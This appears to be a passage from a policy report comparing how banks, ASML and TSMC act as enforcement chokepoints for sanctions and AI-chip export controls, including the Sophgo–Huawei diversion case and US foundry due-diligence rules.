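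New York State's financial regulator also suspended the bank's right to clear dollars for the business lines most involved. BNP Paribas (2014) described this as a one-year suspension of direct clearing from January 2015, mainly in oil, gas and commodity finance. Because only direct clearing was suspended, those businesses could presumably still make dollar payments through another bank. BNP Paribas also had to stop clearing dollars in New York and London as a correspondent for unaffiliated banks for two years. A Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News (2014) said the suspension was a proposed condition for keeping the bank's New York licence, whose loss would have been close to fatal.

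The larger threat worked without New York having to carry it out. Companies that trade in dollars need a bank that can pay in dollars, so a large international bank without access to New York would quickly lose many of its customers. A small bank in Africa or Asia with no American office is also at risk, because its correspondent bank can close its account. An American penalty on one correspondent therefore gives many banks abroad a reason to check their customers, even where US regulators have no authority over those banks.

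As part of the settlement, the Federal Reserve (2014) and BNP Paribas's French supervisor jointly ordered the bank to set up a programme to ensure that it complied with US sanctions law worldwide. Manhattan's district attorney, whose office had by then resolved seven such cases against large international banks, said the cases had changed how all banks do business. He was assessing his own work, but figures on correspondent accounts provide some independent evidence that banks became more cautious.

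### The retreat of correspondents

Rice and colleagues found that the number of active correspondents fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments grew. Their count is separate for each pair of countries, so a bank that deals with several countries appears several times.

The decline continued. Data from CPMI (2023), a committee of central banks that works on payment systems, show that the number fell by 19 percent in North America and 47 percent in the rest of the Americas from 2011 to 2022, when the series ends. For dollar payments alone, the declines ranged more widely, from 19 percent in North America to 55 percent in Oceania.

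Fear of penalties explains only part of this. In a 2017 survey that Rice and colleagues cite, about 40 percent of banks gave a change of business strategy as a reason for ending relationships. About a third said some relationships were no longer worth their cost, including the cost of checking the respondent. About 22 percent named compliance and reputation. These categories overlap, since the risk of prosecution can make a relationship not worth its cost.

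Rice and colleagues also found that countries FATF had repeatedly designated as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents, and that countries with more perceived corruption lost more as well. Time on the US sanctions list did not have the expected effect. South Sudan and Congo, both under sanctions for years, gained correspondents. Rice and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, but it suggests that banks reacted more to weak controls in a country than to US sanctions on it.

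CPMI's breakdown by currency also counts against a purely American explanation. If US penalties were driving the retreat, dollar relationships should have fallen much faster than euro relationships. That happened in Eastern Europe, where dollar relationships fell 46 percent and euro relationships 36 percent. But euro relationships fell further in 10 of the 22 subregions, including most of Africa. European authorities also impose fines, and a bank that drops a respondent over weak controls may well close its accounts in every currency.

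Few countries have lost access altogether. Most can still be reached through longer chains of banks, at a higher price, but Rice and colleagues warn that some users may turn to unregulated channels. A longer chain also puts the New York bank further from the customer whose payment it has to check. Caution also concentrates the business in fewer, larger banks as smaller correspondents leave.

### Routes around the dollar

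Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect gives its targets a reason to build another route. Europe tried first, when France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX in 2019 to keep some trade with Iran going after the American sanctions returned. To avoid sending money across the border, INSTEX would have a European importer of Iranian goods pay a European exporter to Iran, and its Iranian counterpart would match the two Iranian companies in the same way. INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. The scheme needed companies willing to trade with Iran, but most companies large enough to matter also sold to the United States.

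Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014. It has several hundred users, most of them Russian, and the EU has forbidden EU companies operating outside Russia to connect to it.

China's Cross-border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) is much larger. It opened in 2015 to clear payments in yuan, and revised rules that took effect in early 2026 let it handle other currencies, as Business Standard's *How China's CIPS could gain from Iran war and challenge dollar grip* reports. By the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, according to the Chinese newspaper 经济日报's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026), up from 193 and 1,573 at the end of 2025.

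The table compares CIPS with CHIPS. The CIPS values come from FXC Intelligence (2025) and from HK01's *人民幣跨境支付系統再擴張 覆蓋全球192個國家及地區* (2026), which reports 120.3 trillion yuan for the first seven months of 2026. The last two rows extend part-year figures to a full year.

| | CHIPS | CIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct participants, 2026 | 42 | 211 |
| Value in 2024 | $463 trillion | 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) |
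| Annual pace in 2026 | about $550 trillion | about 206 trillion yuan |
| Change since 2024 | about +20% | about +18% (in yuan) |

The value of payments through CIPS, China's renminbi payment system, more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, while the value through CHIPS, a dollar clearing system, grew by about a tenth. Since then the two have grown at similar rates, and CHIPS still handles close to twenty times as much. Heavy use of the dollar system for enforcement has not visibly driven away its ordinary users.

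CIPS may be growing for reasons other than sanctions. Its volume rose by 63 percent in March 2026, after war broke out in Iran, and some observers suspected sanctions evasion. The French bank Natixis instead attributed the increase mainly to China's greater use of the yuan in its own cross-border payments, as etnet's *【聚焦人幣】法國外貿銀行：無論伊朗局勢或制裁情況如何，人民幣跨境支付系統都將強勁增長* (2026) reports. Yuan payments through Swift, which parties under sanctions cannot use, were rising at the same time. Natixis's explanation is reasonable for most of the growth, but it doesn't rule out some evasion.

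CIPS also depends partly on Swift, the network it might replace, because indirect participants still need Swift to send instructions to direct ones. Direct participants can pay each other without it, and a yuan payment between them need not involve an American bank. But the four Chinese banks in CHIPS all have large dollar businesses to protect, which is presumably why Chinese banks turned away Russian payments that they could have made in yuan.

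Enforcement aims at a small number of users, so total volume is not the best test of whether the chokepoint is weakening. Alternatives to dollar clearing and SWIFT may help parties under sanctions long before they matter to anyone else. Iran's oil exports had recovered to well over a million barrels a day by 2023, mostly to China, while many of its banks remained cut off. Such trade needs only a few small banks with no dollar business to lose. Members of the BRICS group, which includes China, Russia and Iran, are now discussing links between their national payment systems.

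### The middle of a payment and the start of a supply chain

Bank enforcement gets much of its international force from a few dozen clearing banks and one messaging cooperative, SWIFT. Thousands of banks know the customers, and the threat of losing a dollar account gives them a reason to check those customers. Banking is therefore more like compute than the number of banks suggests, although the two systems are concentrated at different points.

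Each payment passes through the narrow part of the banking system, so a bank that loses access in January cannot make its February payments. The compute supply chain is narrowest near the beginning, before anyone knows who will use the chip. A supplier can refuse the next order, but chips it has already sold will usually keep working.

Even dollar clearing, the narrow part of the banking system, has about forty participants, so other banks could take over the payments when New York suspended part of BNP Paribas's dollar clearing. In the compute supply chain, suspending the only supplier of a machine would cut off legitimate customers as well as forbidden ones.

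## ASML and the export licensing of lithography machines

A New York clearing bank can stop a payment in progress, whereas ASML can only stop a factory from getting a machine, often years before anyone would have used the chips made with it. But ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so a buyer it refuses has no other supplier.

### How the machines print a chip

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The factory etches the pattern, adds new material and repeats the process for each layer of the chip. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, explains what limits the size of the pattern:

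$$\text{CD} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print. The wavelength of the light is $\lambda$, and the numerical aperture, NA, describes how well the optics gather and focus it. The factor $k_1$ depends on the rest of the process.

The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They are called immersion machines because they keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard EUV machine has a numerical aperture of 0.33. If $k_1$ is 0.3, the immersion machine can print features of about 43 nanometres and the standard EUV machine features of about 12 nanometres. ASML's newest EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55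 and, at the same $k_1$, can print features of about 7 nanometres.

A chipmaker without EUV can still produce fine patterns by splitting each one into several coarser patterns and exposing the wafer several times. This technique, called *multiple patterning*, needs more masks, more time and very precise alignment. If each exposure ruined 2 percent of the chips, ten layers with one exposure each would leave 82 percent working, while ten layers with four exposures each would leave 45 percent.

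### One seller and a handful of buyers

EUV light is hard to produce, and both air and glass absorb it. ASML's machines create the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, then guide it with mirrors in a vacuum. ASML introduced its main EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in DUV, but neither makes an EUV machine.

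A new rival would also need optics. ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, under an exclusive arrangement, and says it would effectively be unable to do business if Zeiss stopped supplying it. ASML's monopoly therefore depends on a second chokepoint in Germany.

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, along with 279 DUV machines, according to *Financial performance* in the same annual report. The EUV buyers are the companies that make the most advanced processors and memory: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, is starting to buy them too. ASML's largest customer accounted for 23.9 percent of its total sales in 2025, and its two largest together accounted for 38 percent.

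Identifying the customer, which takes banks a lot of effort, is therefore easy when the product is an EUV machine. A government official could personally review every sale, since there is only about one a week.

### From one blocked sale to a licensing system

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy US pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to the Dutch technology news site IO+ (*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML has still not shipped an EUV machine to China.

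Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which the government had not yet restricted. IO+ reports that they bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are probably running in Chinese factories. They have used multiple patterning to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, at higher cost and with more waste. Denying China EUV machines therefore made its AI chips more expensive and probably scarcer, but did not stop their production.

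The controls then spread to older equipment. In October 2022 the United States restricted the support that Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China, even for equipment that was not American. The Dutch government announced its own limits in 2023 and later expanded them. The Independent reports that this policy is seen as part of the American effort. ASML now needs a licence to export any EUV machine and certain DUV immersion machines. In January 2025 the Netherlands added some equipment that measures and inspects wafers to its controls.

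The European Union put some of the Dutch controls on its common list in November 2025. This changed nothing for ASML, which already needed Dutch licences, but a German company reselling a used immersion machine outside the EU would now need a licence too.

In 2025, BIS also issued a rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. This would have had exporters check ownership, as banks do at a 25 percent threshold. The United States suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade agreement with China. ASML had expected the rule to affect only a limited number of its business partners.

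### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would go much further. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, sets out how the Senate version would work:

1. The United States negotiates with allied countries to secure export restrictions comparable to its own.
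2. After 150 days, which it can extend by up to 90 under certain conditions, it decides whether the negotiations have succeeded.
3. If diplomacy is exhausted and more delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department must restrict certain foreign equipment itself.

The restrictions would cover repairs, software updates and other technical services for machines at designated Chinese factories. Suppliers could apply for a licence, but the policy would be to refuse.

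The original House version of the MATCH Act covered every DUV immersion machine, whatever its performance. After the industry objected, a House committee replaced it with a narrower text, which it approved by 36 votes to 8, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Under the narrower text, US agencies would identify "key chokepoint" equipment, such as the light sources in DUV machines, and press allies to adopt controls with the same practical effect as American ones.

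Neither chamber had passed the bill by mid-October. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, and in late November a spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, told the Epoch Times that she expected it to be included.

### What ASML can enforce

ASML can refuse to sell a machine, and after a sale it can withhold parts, software and engineers. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs ASML staff to install it, so a forbidden buyer would struggle to get one through a shell company. Older machines are easier to resell. About 95 percent of the systems that ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and many owners sell the ones they no longer need.

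ASML mostly carries out officials' decisions. It applies for the licence but doesn't control the licensing process or the criteria. Its role resembles Swift's duty to refuse in 2022, except that ASML also has to work out which products and services need a licence.

ASML knows much less about what happens inside the factory. Its engineers work on customers' premises, and its software measures how accurately a machine prints, but the machine will print whatever pattern is on the chipmaker's mask. The same immersion machine can print layers for a car's controller or an AI processor. Unlike a foundry, ASML generally doesn't know who ordered the chips, and it has no way to find out what AI models anyone later trains on them. In Farrell and Newman's terms, ASML gives a state a very strong chokepoint effect (the power to cut off access) but almost no panopticon effect (the ability to gather information).

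Governments partly get around this by controlling factories instead of uses. The American limits on support apply to factories that make advanced chips, and the Senate bill would designate particular facilities. This is workable because a factory is large and hard to disguise, but a refusal then affects everything the factory makes, including ordinary chips that no one wanted to restrict.

### Withholding service

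ASML has some power over machines it has already sold because chipmakers depend on its servicing to limit interruptions and improve performance. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales.

Without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, according to a forecast in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Chinese chipmakers would try to prevent this. ASML warns investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or find other companies to do it. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that some older DUV machines in China are already getting upgrades through the grey market. Critics of the bill argue that a freeze would encourage Chinese engineers to take the machines apart and copy them.

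A complete ban would also leave ASML knowing even less about how its machines are used, because its engineers are among the few outsiders who regularly enter these factories. It would weaken the government's leverage too, because the government can threaten to withdraw service many times, but once it does, the factory has little more to lose from ASML.

### The delay before computing power falls

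A country that is refused new lithography machines can keep running the ones it has, so the effect on its chip supply builds up gradually. Suppose its factories make 100 batches of AI chips a year, and new machines would have raised annual output by a further 30 batches each year, starting in the second. Without them, output stays at 100. After two years the country has made 200 batches instead of 230, or 13 percent fewer. After four years it has made 400 instead of 580, or 31 percent fewer. The percentage loss in total computing power is smaller still, because the country also has the chips that were in its data centres before the refusal.

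Stockpiles add to the delay. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. Processor makers may have smaller stockpiles, but AI systems need memory too. Turning a wafer into finished chips can also take up to six months, and the chips must then be packaged, installed in servers and connected in a data centre.

Lithography controls can therefore limit a country's computing power over many years, but they can do almost nothing to stop a training run next month. A service ban should work faster than a sales ban because it reduces the output of existing machines, but even a service ban would take a year or more if the yield estimate is right.

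An international agreement could use this layer of the supply chain more aggressively. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how governments might enforce limits on AI development. They argue that, in the worst case, governments could halt the production of new AI chips because so few factories and suppliers exist. They also think that a secret factory could not yet make leading AI chips. But they assess only technical feasibility and set aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty issues that the United States and the Netherlands are now arguing about.

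### What ASML stands to lose

ASML's sales to China are large but have become a smaller share of its business. The last column below is the product of the other two, and the 2026 row uses ASML's October forecast.

| Year | Total sales | China's share | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | 36.1% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | 29.1% | €9.5 billion |
| 2026 | €44–45 billion | about 20% | about €9 billion |

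China's share of ASML's sales has nearly halved, mostly because other customers are buying more. The revenue ASML has at stake in China has fallen by only about an eighth.

Refusing to sell EUV machines to China probably costs ASML little at present. Demand is high enough that some customers have shown interest in orders for 2029 and 2030, and Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build, so a machine that can't go to China will usually go to another buyer. That is much less likely for DUV machines. ASML sold a quarter fewer of them in 2025 than in 2024, and its sales outside EUV came mainly from Chinese factories making mainstream chips. ASML therefore has the strongest reason to resist the controls Washington now wants to add.

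Estimates of the possible loss vary widely. IO+ gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usual figure for Chinese service revenue, and up to $9 billion for all sales to China. Its November article reports a warning from Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, that a full service ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent. That looks too high for service alone, because China would have to account for more than half of ASML's service and upgrade sales worldwide. The estimate presumably also includes lost machine sales.

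Dassen has argued publicly that the MATCH Act would lead China to develop rival machines faster. He told reporters in October that keeping immersion technology out of China "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and supports the bill, expects China to build its own industry anyway and eventually use it to push ASML out of the market.

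Both men expect Chinese competition but disagree about how much a ban would speed it up. Dassen could be right despite his obvious commercial interest, because a Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on an untested local machine. However, China was already funding domestic tools while ASML's DUV machines were on sale, and it can study each machine it buys. The evidence so far doesn't settle how large either effect is.

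### The Hague between Washington and Beijing

The Dutch government has sometimes acted against ASML's wishes. It blocked the EUV sale in 2019 and restricted DUV machines in 2023, both at a cost to the country's most important technology company. In 2026 it took the same side as ASML. IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) reports that by May the government was arguing for case-by-case licences and for keeping control of its own export policy.

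Washington kept up the pressure by using the prospect of the MATCH Act to seek an almost complete ban on supplying and servicing ASML's machines in China, according to CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site citing Dutch reporting. This resembles the threat to close foreign banks' dollar accounts, but the Dutch had not given in by November. That month, their government called the bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). A week later, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass.

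Besides protecting ASML's revenue, the Netherlands wants to decide what leaves its territory, and it fears Chinese retaliation. In 2026, China adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML might have to violate either American or Chinese law, much as Swift had to choose between Europe and the United States in 2018. ASML's machines also contain magnets made with rare earths, whose export China restricted in 2025 before suspending the rules for a year.

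American motives are mixed too. Zhang lists fair competition among equipment manufacturers as one of the bill's aims. American toolmakers already face US restrictions on sales to China, so they would benefit if the same restrictions applied to their foreign rivals.

### Chinese lithography machines

China has begun making immersion DUV machines on a small scale. CNews, citing The Information, reports plans for five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first buyers. A state-owned company in Shanghai leads the work. Analysts have questioned whether China can increase production quickly, and Chinese suppliers cannot yet meet domestic demand.

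Twenty machines would equal about 7 percent of the DUV machines ASML sold in 2025. At 20 machines a year, China would need 15 years to replace the 300 or so ASML machines it already has, although the rate would presumably rise. A count of machines also doesn't show how many good wafers each machine produces, or how well it aligns the repeated exposures that an advanced chip requires.

China's EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. A production machine has to print wafers quickly, accurately and reliably. ASML's current standard model handles 220 wafers an hour, and the company took about five years from introducing its EUV platform to shipping a machine for high-volume manufacturing. Chinese engineers may move faster because they know the method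 works and some of them used to work for ASML. But they would also have to find substitutes for Zeiss's optics and many other specialised parts.

China could weaken the controls without matching ASML's total output. AI processors use only part of China's chipmaking capacity, so the government could reserve its best machines for them and leave less demanding products to older equipment. Even a few dozen reliable immersion machines could then matter for AI, long before China could supply its whole chip industry.

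## TSMC and the duty of foundries to vet chip designers

A foundry knows who placed each order and receives the design before it makes anything, while ASML rarely knows whose chips its machines will print. TSMC is therefore the first company in the supply chain that could recognise a forbidden AI chip and refuse to make it. But in 2023 and 2024 it made millions of dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) that apparently went to Huawei, a main target of US export controls.

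### The Sophgo case

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

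That November, BIS ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, BIS added 16 organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two were in Singapore.

In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies put the number of dies at more than two million, citing government officials. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly three million. John Moolenaar, the House committee chairman who supports the MATCH Act, wrote of "millions" in a 2026 letter described in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two dies, so two to three million dies would make 1 to 1.5 million of those chips, less any that Huawei spoiled in packaging.

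Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. For large sales, BIS can demand at most twice the value of the goods. It demanded that maximum from the American toolmaker Applied Materials, which sent about $126 million of equipment through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The $252 million penalty was the second-highest BIS had ever imposed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. firm, Korean subsidiary to pay $252M penalty for illegal exports* (2026). A $1 billion penalty for TSMC would therefore imply at least $500 million of illegal sales, or roughly $170 to $250 per die.

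Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) does not list TSMC among the notable settlements of early 2026. If BIS penalises TSMC, the company's prompt notice may reduce the penalty. Exyte, a German engineering company that reported its own violations, paid $1.5 million when the maximum was over $5 million.

A penalty capped at twice the sale value is a fairly weak deterrent against deliberate cheating. Suppose a foundry keeps half of the price as profit. It would gain $250 million on $500 million of illegal sales and risk a $1 billion penalty, so cheating would lose money on average only if the chance of paying the penalty exceeded one in four. But there is no public evidence that TSMC knew where the dies were going, and BIS can penalise an exporter without proving knowledge. For a foundry that means to comply, $10 million of extra checks would pay for itself if it reduced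 the chance of a $1 billion penalty by more than one percentage point.

### What TSMC could see

The obvious question is how TSMC could make a Huawei processor without recognising it. A designer gives the foundry a file describing the shapes to print in each layer of the chip, so the evidence was, in a sense, on TSMC's own computers. But US controls depend mainly on computing power, and a foundry can't easily read that from the shapes. The measure is total processing performance (TPP):

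$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times R \times b$$

Here $R$ is the largest number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and $b$ is the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that can do 500 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, slightly more than Nvidia's H100. A TPP of 4,800 is enough to put a data-centre chip in the most tightly controlled category. $R$ depends on the chip's clock speed and on how many of its arithmetic circuits can work at once, and the foundry largely relied on the customer for both figures.

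The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set new duties for foundries, explains that some contracts forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, which could also hide a chip's purpose. The purpose could be hidden too if the customer takes the dies unpackaged and has another company combine them into something more powerful than any single die.

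In October 2023, BIS told foundries to look more closely at any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The warning did not cover chips with fewer transistors, but BIS later concluded that such a chip could still exceed the performance limits.

Checking the customer's identity would probably not have been enough either, because TSMC needed to know who would get the dies after Sophgo. Sophgo was a working chip company with its own products, so it looked much less suspicious than a newly registered shell company. The kind of search banks do for beneficial owners might also have found nothing, since Huawei didn't need to own any of Sophgo to receive its chips.

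Having so few foundries made TSMC's mistake larger. Once TSMC had accepted Sophgo, the same mistake let through every later order, because no other foundry was checking. A cross-border payment in dollars, by contrast, passes through several banks, and each checks it again. But having few foundries also helps. It probably gives a bad customer fewer chances to be wrongly accepted, and when TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, Huawei could not simply move the design to another foundry of the same standard, as a launderer might move to another bank.

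### Presuming that a chip is controlled

The January 2025 rule requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. Before the rule, a foundry could generally accept a customer's account of the chip unless something looked wrong. The presumption covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, and chips whose transistors are not flat. This includes the main processor in any recent smartphone.

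The rule gave foundries and packaging companies three ways to rebut the presumption:

1. The chip's designer is on a list of approved designers or qualifies as an authorised one.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on another BIS list packages the chip and gives the same attestation.

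For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Ordinary chips gain transistors every few years, so more of them would exceed a fixed limit over time.

Nobody has to count transistors one by one. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the dies in the package:

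$$N = \sum_i d_i \times A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the area of die $i$ and $d_i$ is the transistor density its process allows. If a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as 18 billion transistors, well under the limit, but two of them in one package count as 36 billion. The attestation therefore has to come from a company that knows what is in the finished package.

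This test is much cruder than TPP, but it is harder to cheat. The foundry chose the process and can measure the die, so the customer cannot lower the transistor count by describing the chip differently. However, many harmless chips fail the test. A large chip for a network switch may have more than 30 billion transistors and be useless for training AI models. The lists of trusted companies are meant to let most of these chips through.

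### Approved and authorised designers

BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Roughly three-quarters are American. Officials from several US agencies considered each company's ownership, headquarters location, record on export controls, and ability to prevent misuse or diversion. Other designers can apply, unless they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

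Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not yet vetted but considers low-risk because of where they are based. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries made up largely of US allies, and must have no parent in Macau or a country under an arms embargo. They must also give the foundry information about themselves. Every three months, the foundry sends BIS each designer's name and address, the products it bought and how many, and the answers to a vetting form. The form covers whether the company is legitimate, whether it or anyone else in the deal is on a US government list of restricted parties, and whether there are general warning signs, such as a buyer paying too much or a freight company named as the final destination. The foundry must resolve any concern the answers raise before going ahead.

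This status was meant to be temporary. Authorised designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied, and only for 180 days. BIS said the delay would give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to raise the number of approved designers from the original 33 to 53.

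There are 24 approved packaging companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. BIS imposed the reporting duty on foundries because a handful of them deal with a much larger number of designers and packaging companies. It called foundries the companies "best positioned to provide information" about possible diversion.

### A gap in the rule, and the November 2026 revision

The presumption established which chips were controlled, but the duty to get a licence before sending them anywhere in the world came from a separate rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule had also moved an existing licence requirement for these chips to a different part of the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS guidance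 confirmed that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence, wherever they operated, but it was no longer clear whether a foundry needed one to send bare dies to an unvetted designer elsewhere.

In his letter, Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to resolve this. Tom's Hardware describes the May 2025 announcement as a refusal to enforce the foundry rule itself, but Moolenaar complains only of ambiguity, and his description is probably more accurate. He wrote that foundries had generally complied anyway. They may have been careful after the Sophgo case, or had few customers who would have failed the test.

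BIS responded in November 2026 with a rule that formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the new rule concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but National Law Review (2026) lists foreign foundries that make Chinese-designed chips as one of three routes to computing power the rule is meant to close. The new rule made two main changes for foundries.

Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to send a controlled chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. This restores the worldwide requirement without relying on the abandoned rule.

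The new rule also limits the use of transistor counts, as another article in National Law Review (2026) explains. For designers in China and many other restricted countries, an attestation that the chip is below the limit is generally no longer enough, and the designer must be approved or authorised. The same applies to designers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS believes chips are likely to be diverted, and to designers whose ultimate parent is in any of these countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) interprets the change similarly.

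A company headquartered in China cannot become approved or authorised, so the change could affect many ordinary products. Xiaomi's XRing O1, a phone processor made by TSMC, has 19 billion transistors. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC or an approved packaging company could have cleared such a chip by attesting to its size. Now the chip would seem to need a licence. BIS is more certain about Chinese orders, but somewhat less able to separate AI chips from everything else.

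The rules also affect some friendly countries. Israel is in neither of the two country groups, so Israeli designers cannot get authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved. Much of Israel's chip industry belongs to American companies such as Nvidia and Intel, which are approved, so the burden probably falls mostly on independent firms. An Israeli start-up with a new AI chip must now get either a licence or approval before TSMC can send it the finished chips, whereas a German or Japanese start-up can still use authorised status while it waits for approval.

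If these rules had been in force in 2023, they would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders, because Sophgo is Chinese and TSMC would have needed a licence however Sophgo described its design. The rules offer less protection when a trusted designer is careless or deceived. Several approved companies, including Broadcom and Marvell, design custom chips for other businesses. The foundry then deals with a reputable customer but, as with Sophgo, not directly with the intended user.

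### How the foundry's task differs from a bank's

TSMC has roughly 500 customers, only some of which order advanced chips, while a large bank has millions. TSMC can therefore take weeks to investigate each designer, which would be impractical for a bank opening a current account. It also has time to do this, because a new advanced chip takes months to prepare for production. A front company trying to deceive a foundry needs a credible design and many millions of dollars for design work and masks, whereas a money launderer opening a bank account may need only company documents.

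Chips also provide better evidence than bank payments do. A payment for smuggled goods can look exactly like a payment for furniture, but a large die cannot pass for a small one. Dies can also be inspected long after they are made, which is how TechInsights found the connection years after Huawei had lost access to TSMC. But this kind of inspection happens after delivery, and Huawei kept the dies it had received.

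A bank mostly decides for itself which customers to trust and then has to defend its decisions to a supervisor. BIS makes much of that decision for the foundry by keeping a list of approved designers. BIS is better placed to judge, since government agencies may have intelligence about a company that TSMC could never obtain. Delays in vetting then happen at the government, which also takes some of the blame for mistakes. A foundry still has to monitor its approved customers, but it has less reason to ask difficult questions about a company that BIS has approved.

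Banks and foundries also file different kinds of reports. Banks file millions of suspicious activity reports, each based on one institution's suspicion, and FinCEN has to find the useful ones. A foundry's quarterly report covers every authorised designer for which it makes controlled chips, whether or not anything looks wrong. These reports should be few enough for officials to read them all. Every foundry reports to BIS, so the agency could notice a designer placing orders at two foundries, which neither foundry would see alone.

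### Memory makers and packaging companies

A logic die still needs high-bandwidth memory and packaging before it becomes an AI chip, so the government can also stop a forbidden chip at either of these steps.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US controls to some of the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. A memory maker's task is simpler than a foundry's in that it sells its own product and knows the specifications, so no customer can mislead it about whether the memory is controlled. But memory is easier to pass on than a processor designed for one product, because the same memory stacks can go into different companies' chips.

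In August 2024, four months before BIS announced restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, Reuters reported that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory because they expected such restrictions. The purchases broke no rule. A company that sells a storable product can enforce a ban only from the day it takes effect, so customers with advance warning can stock up first.

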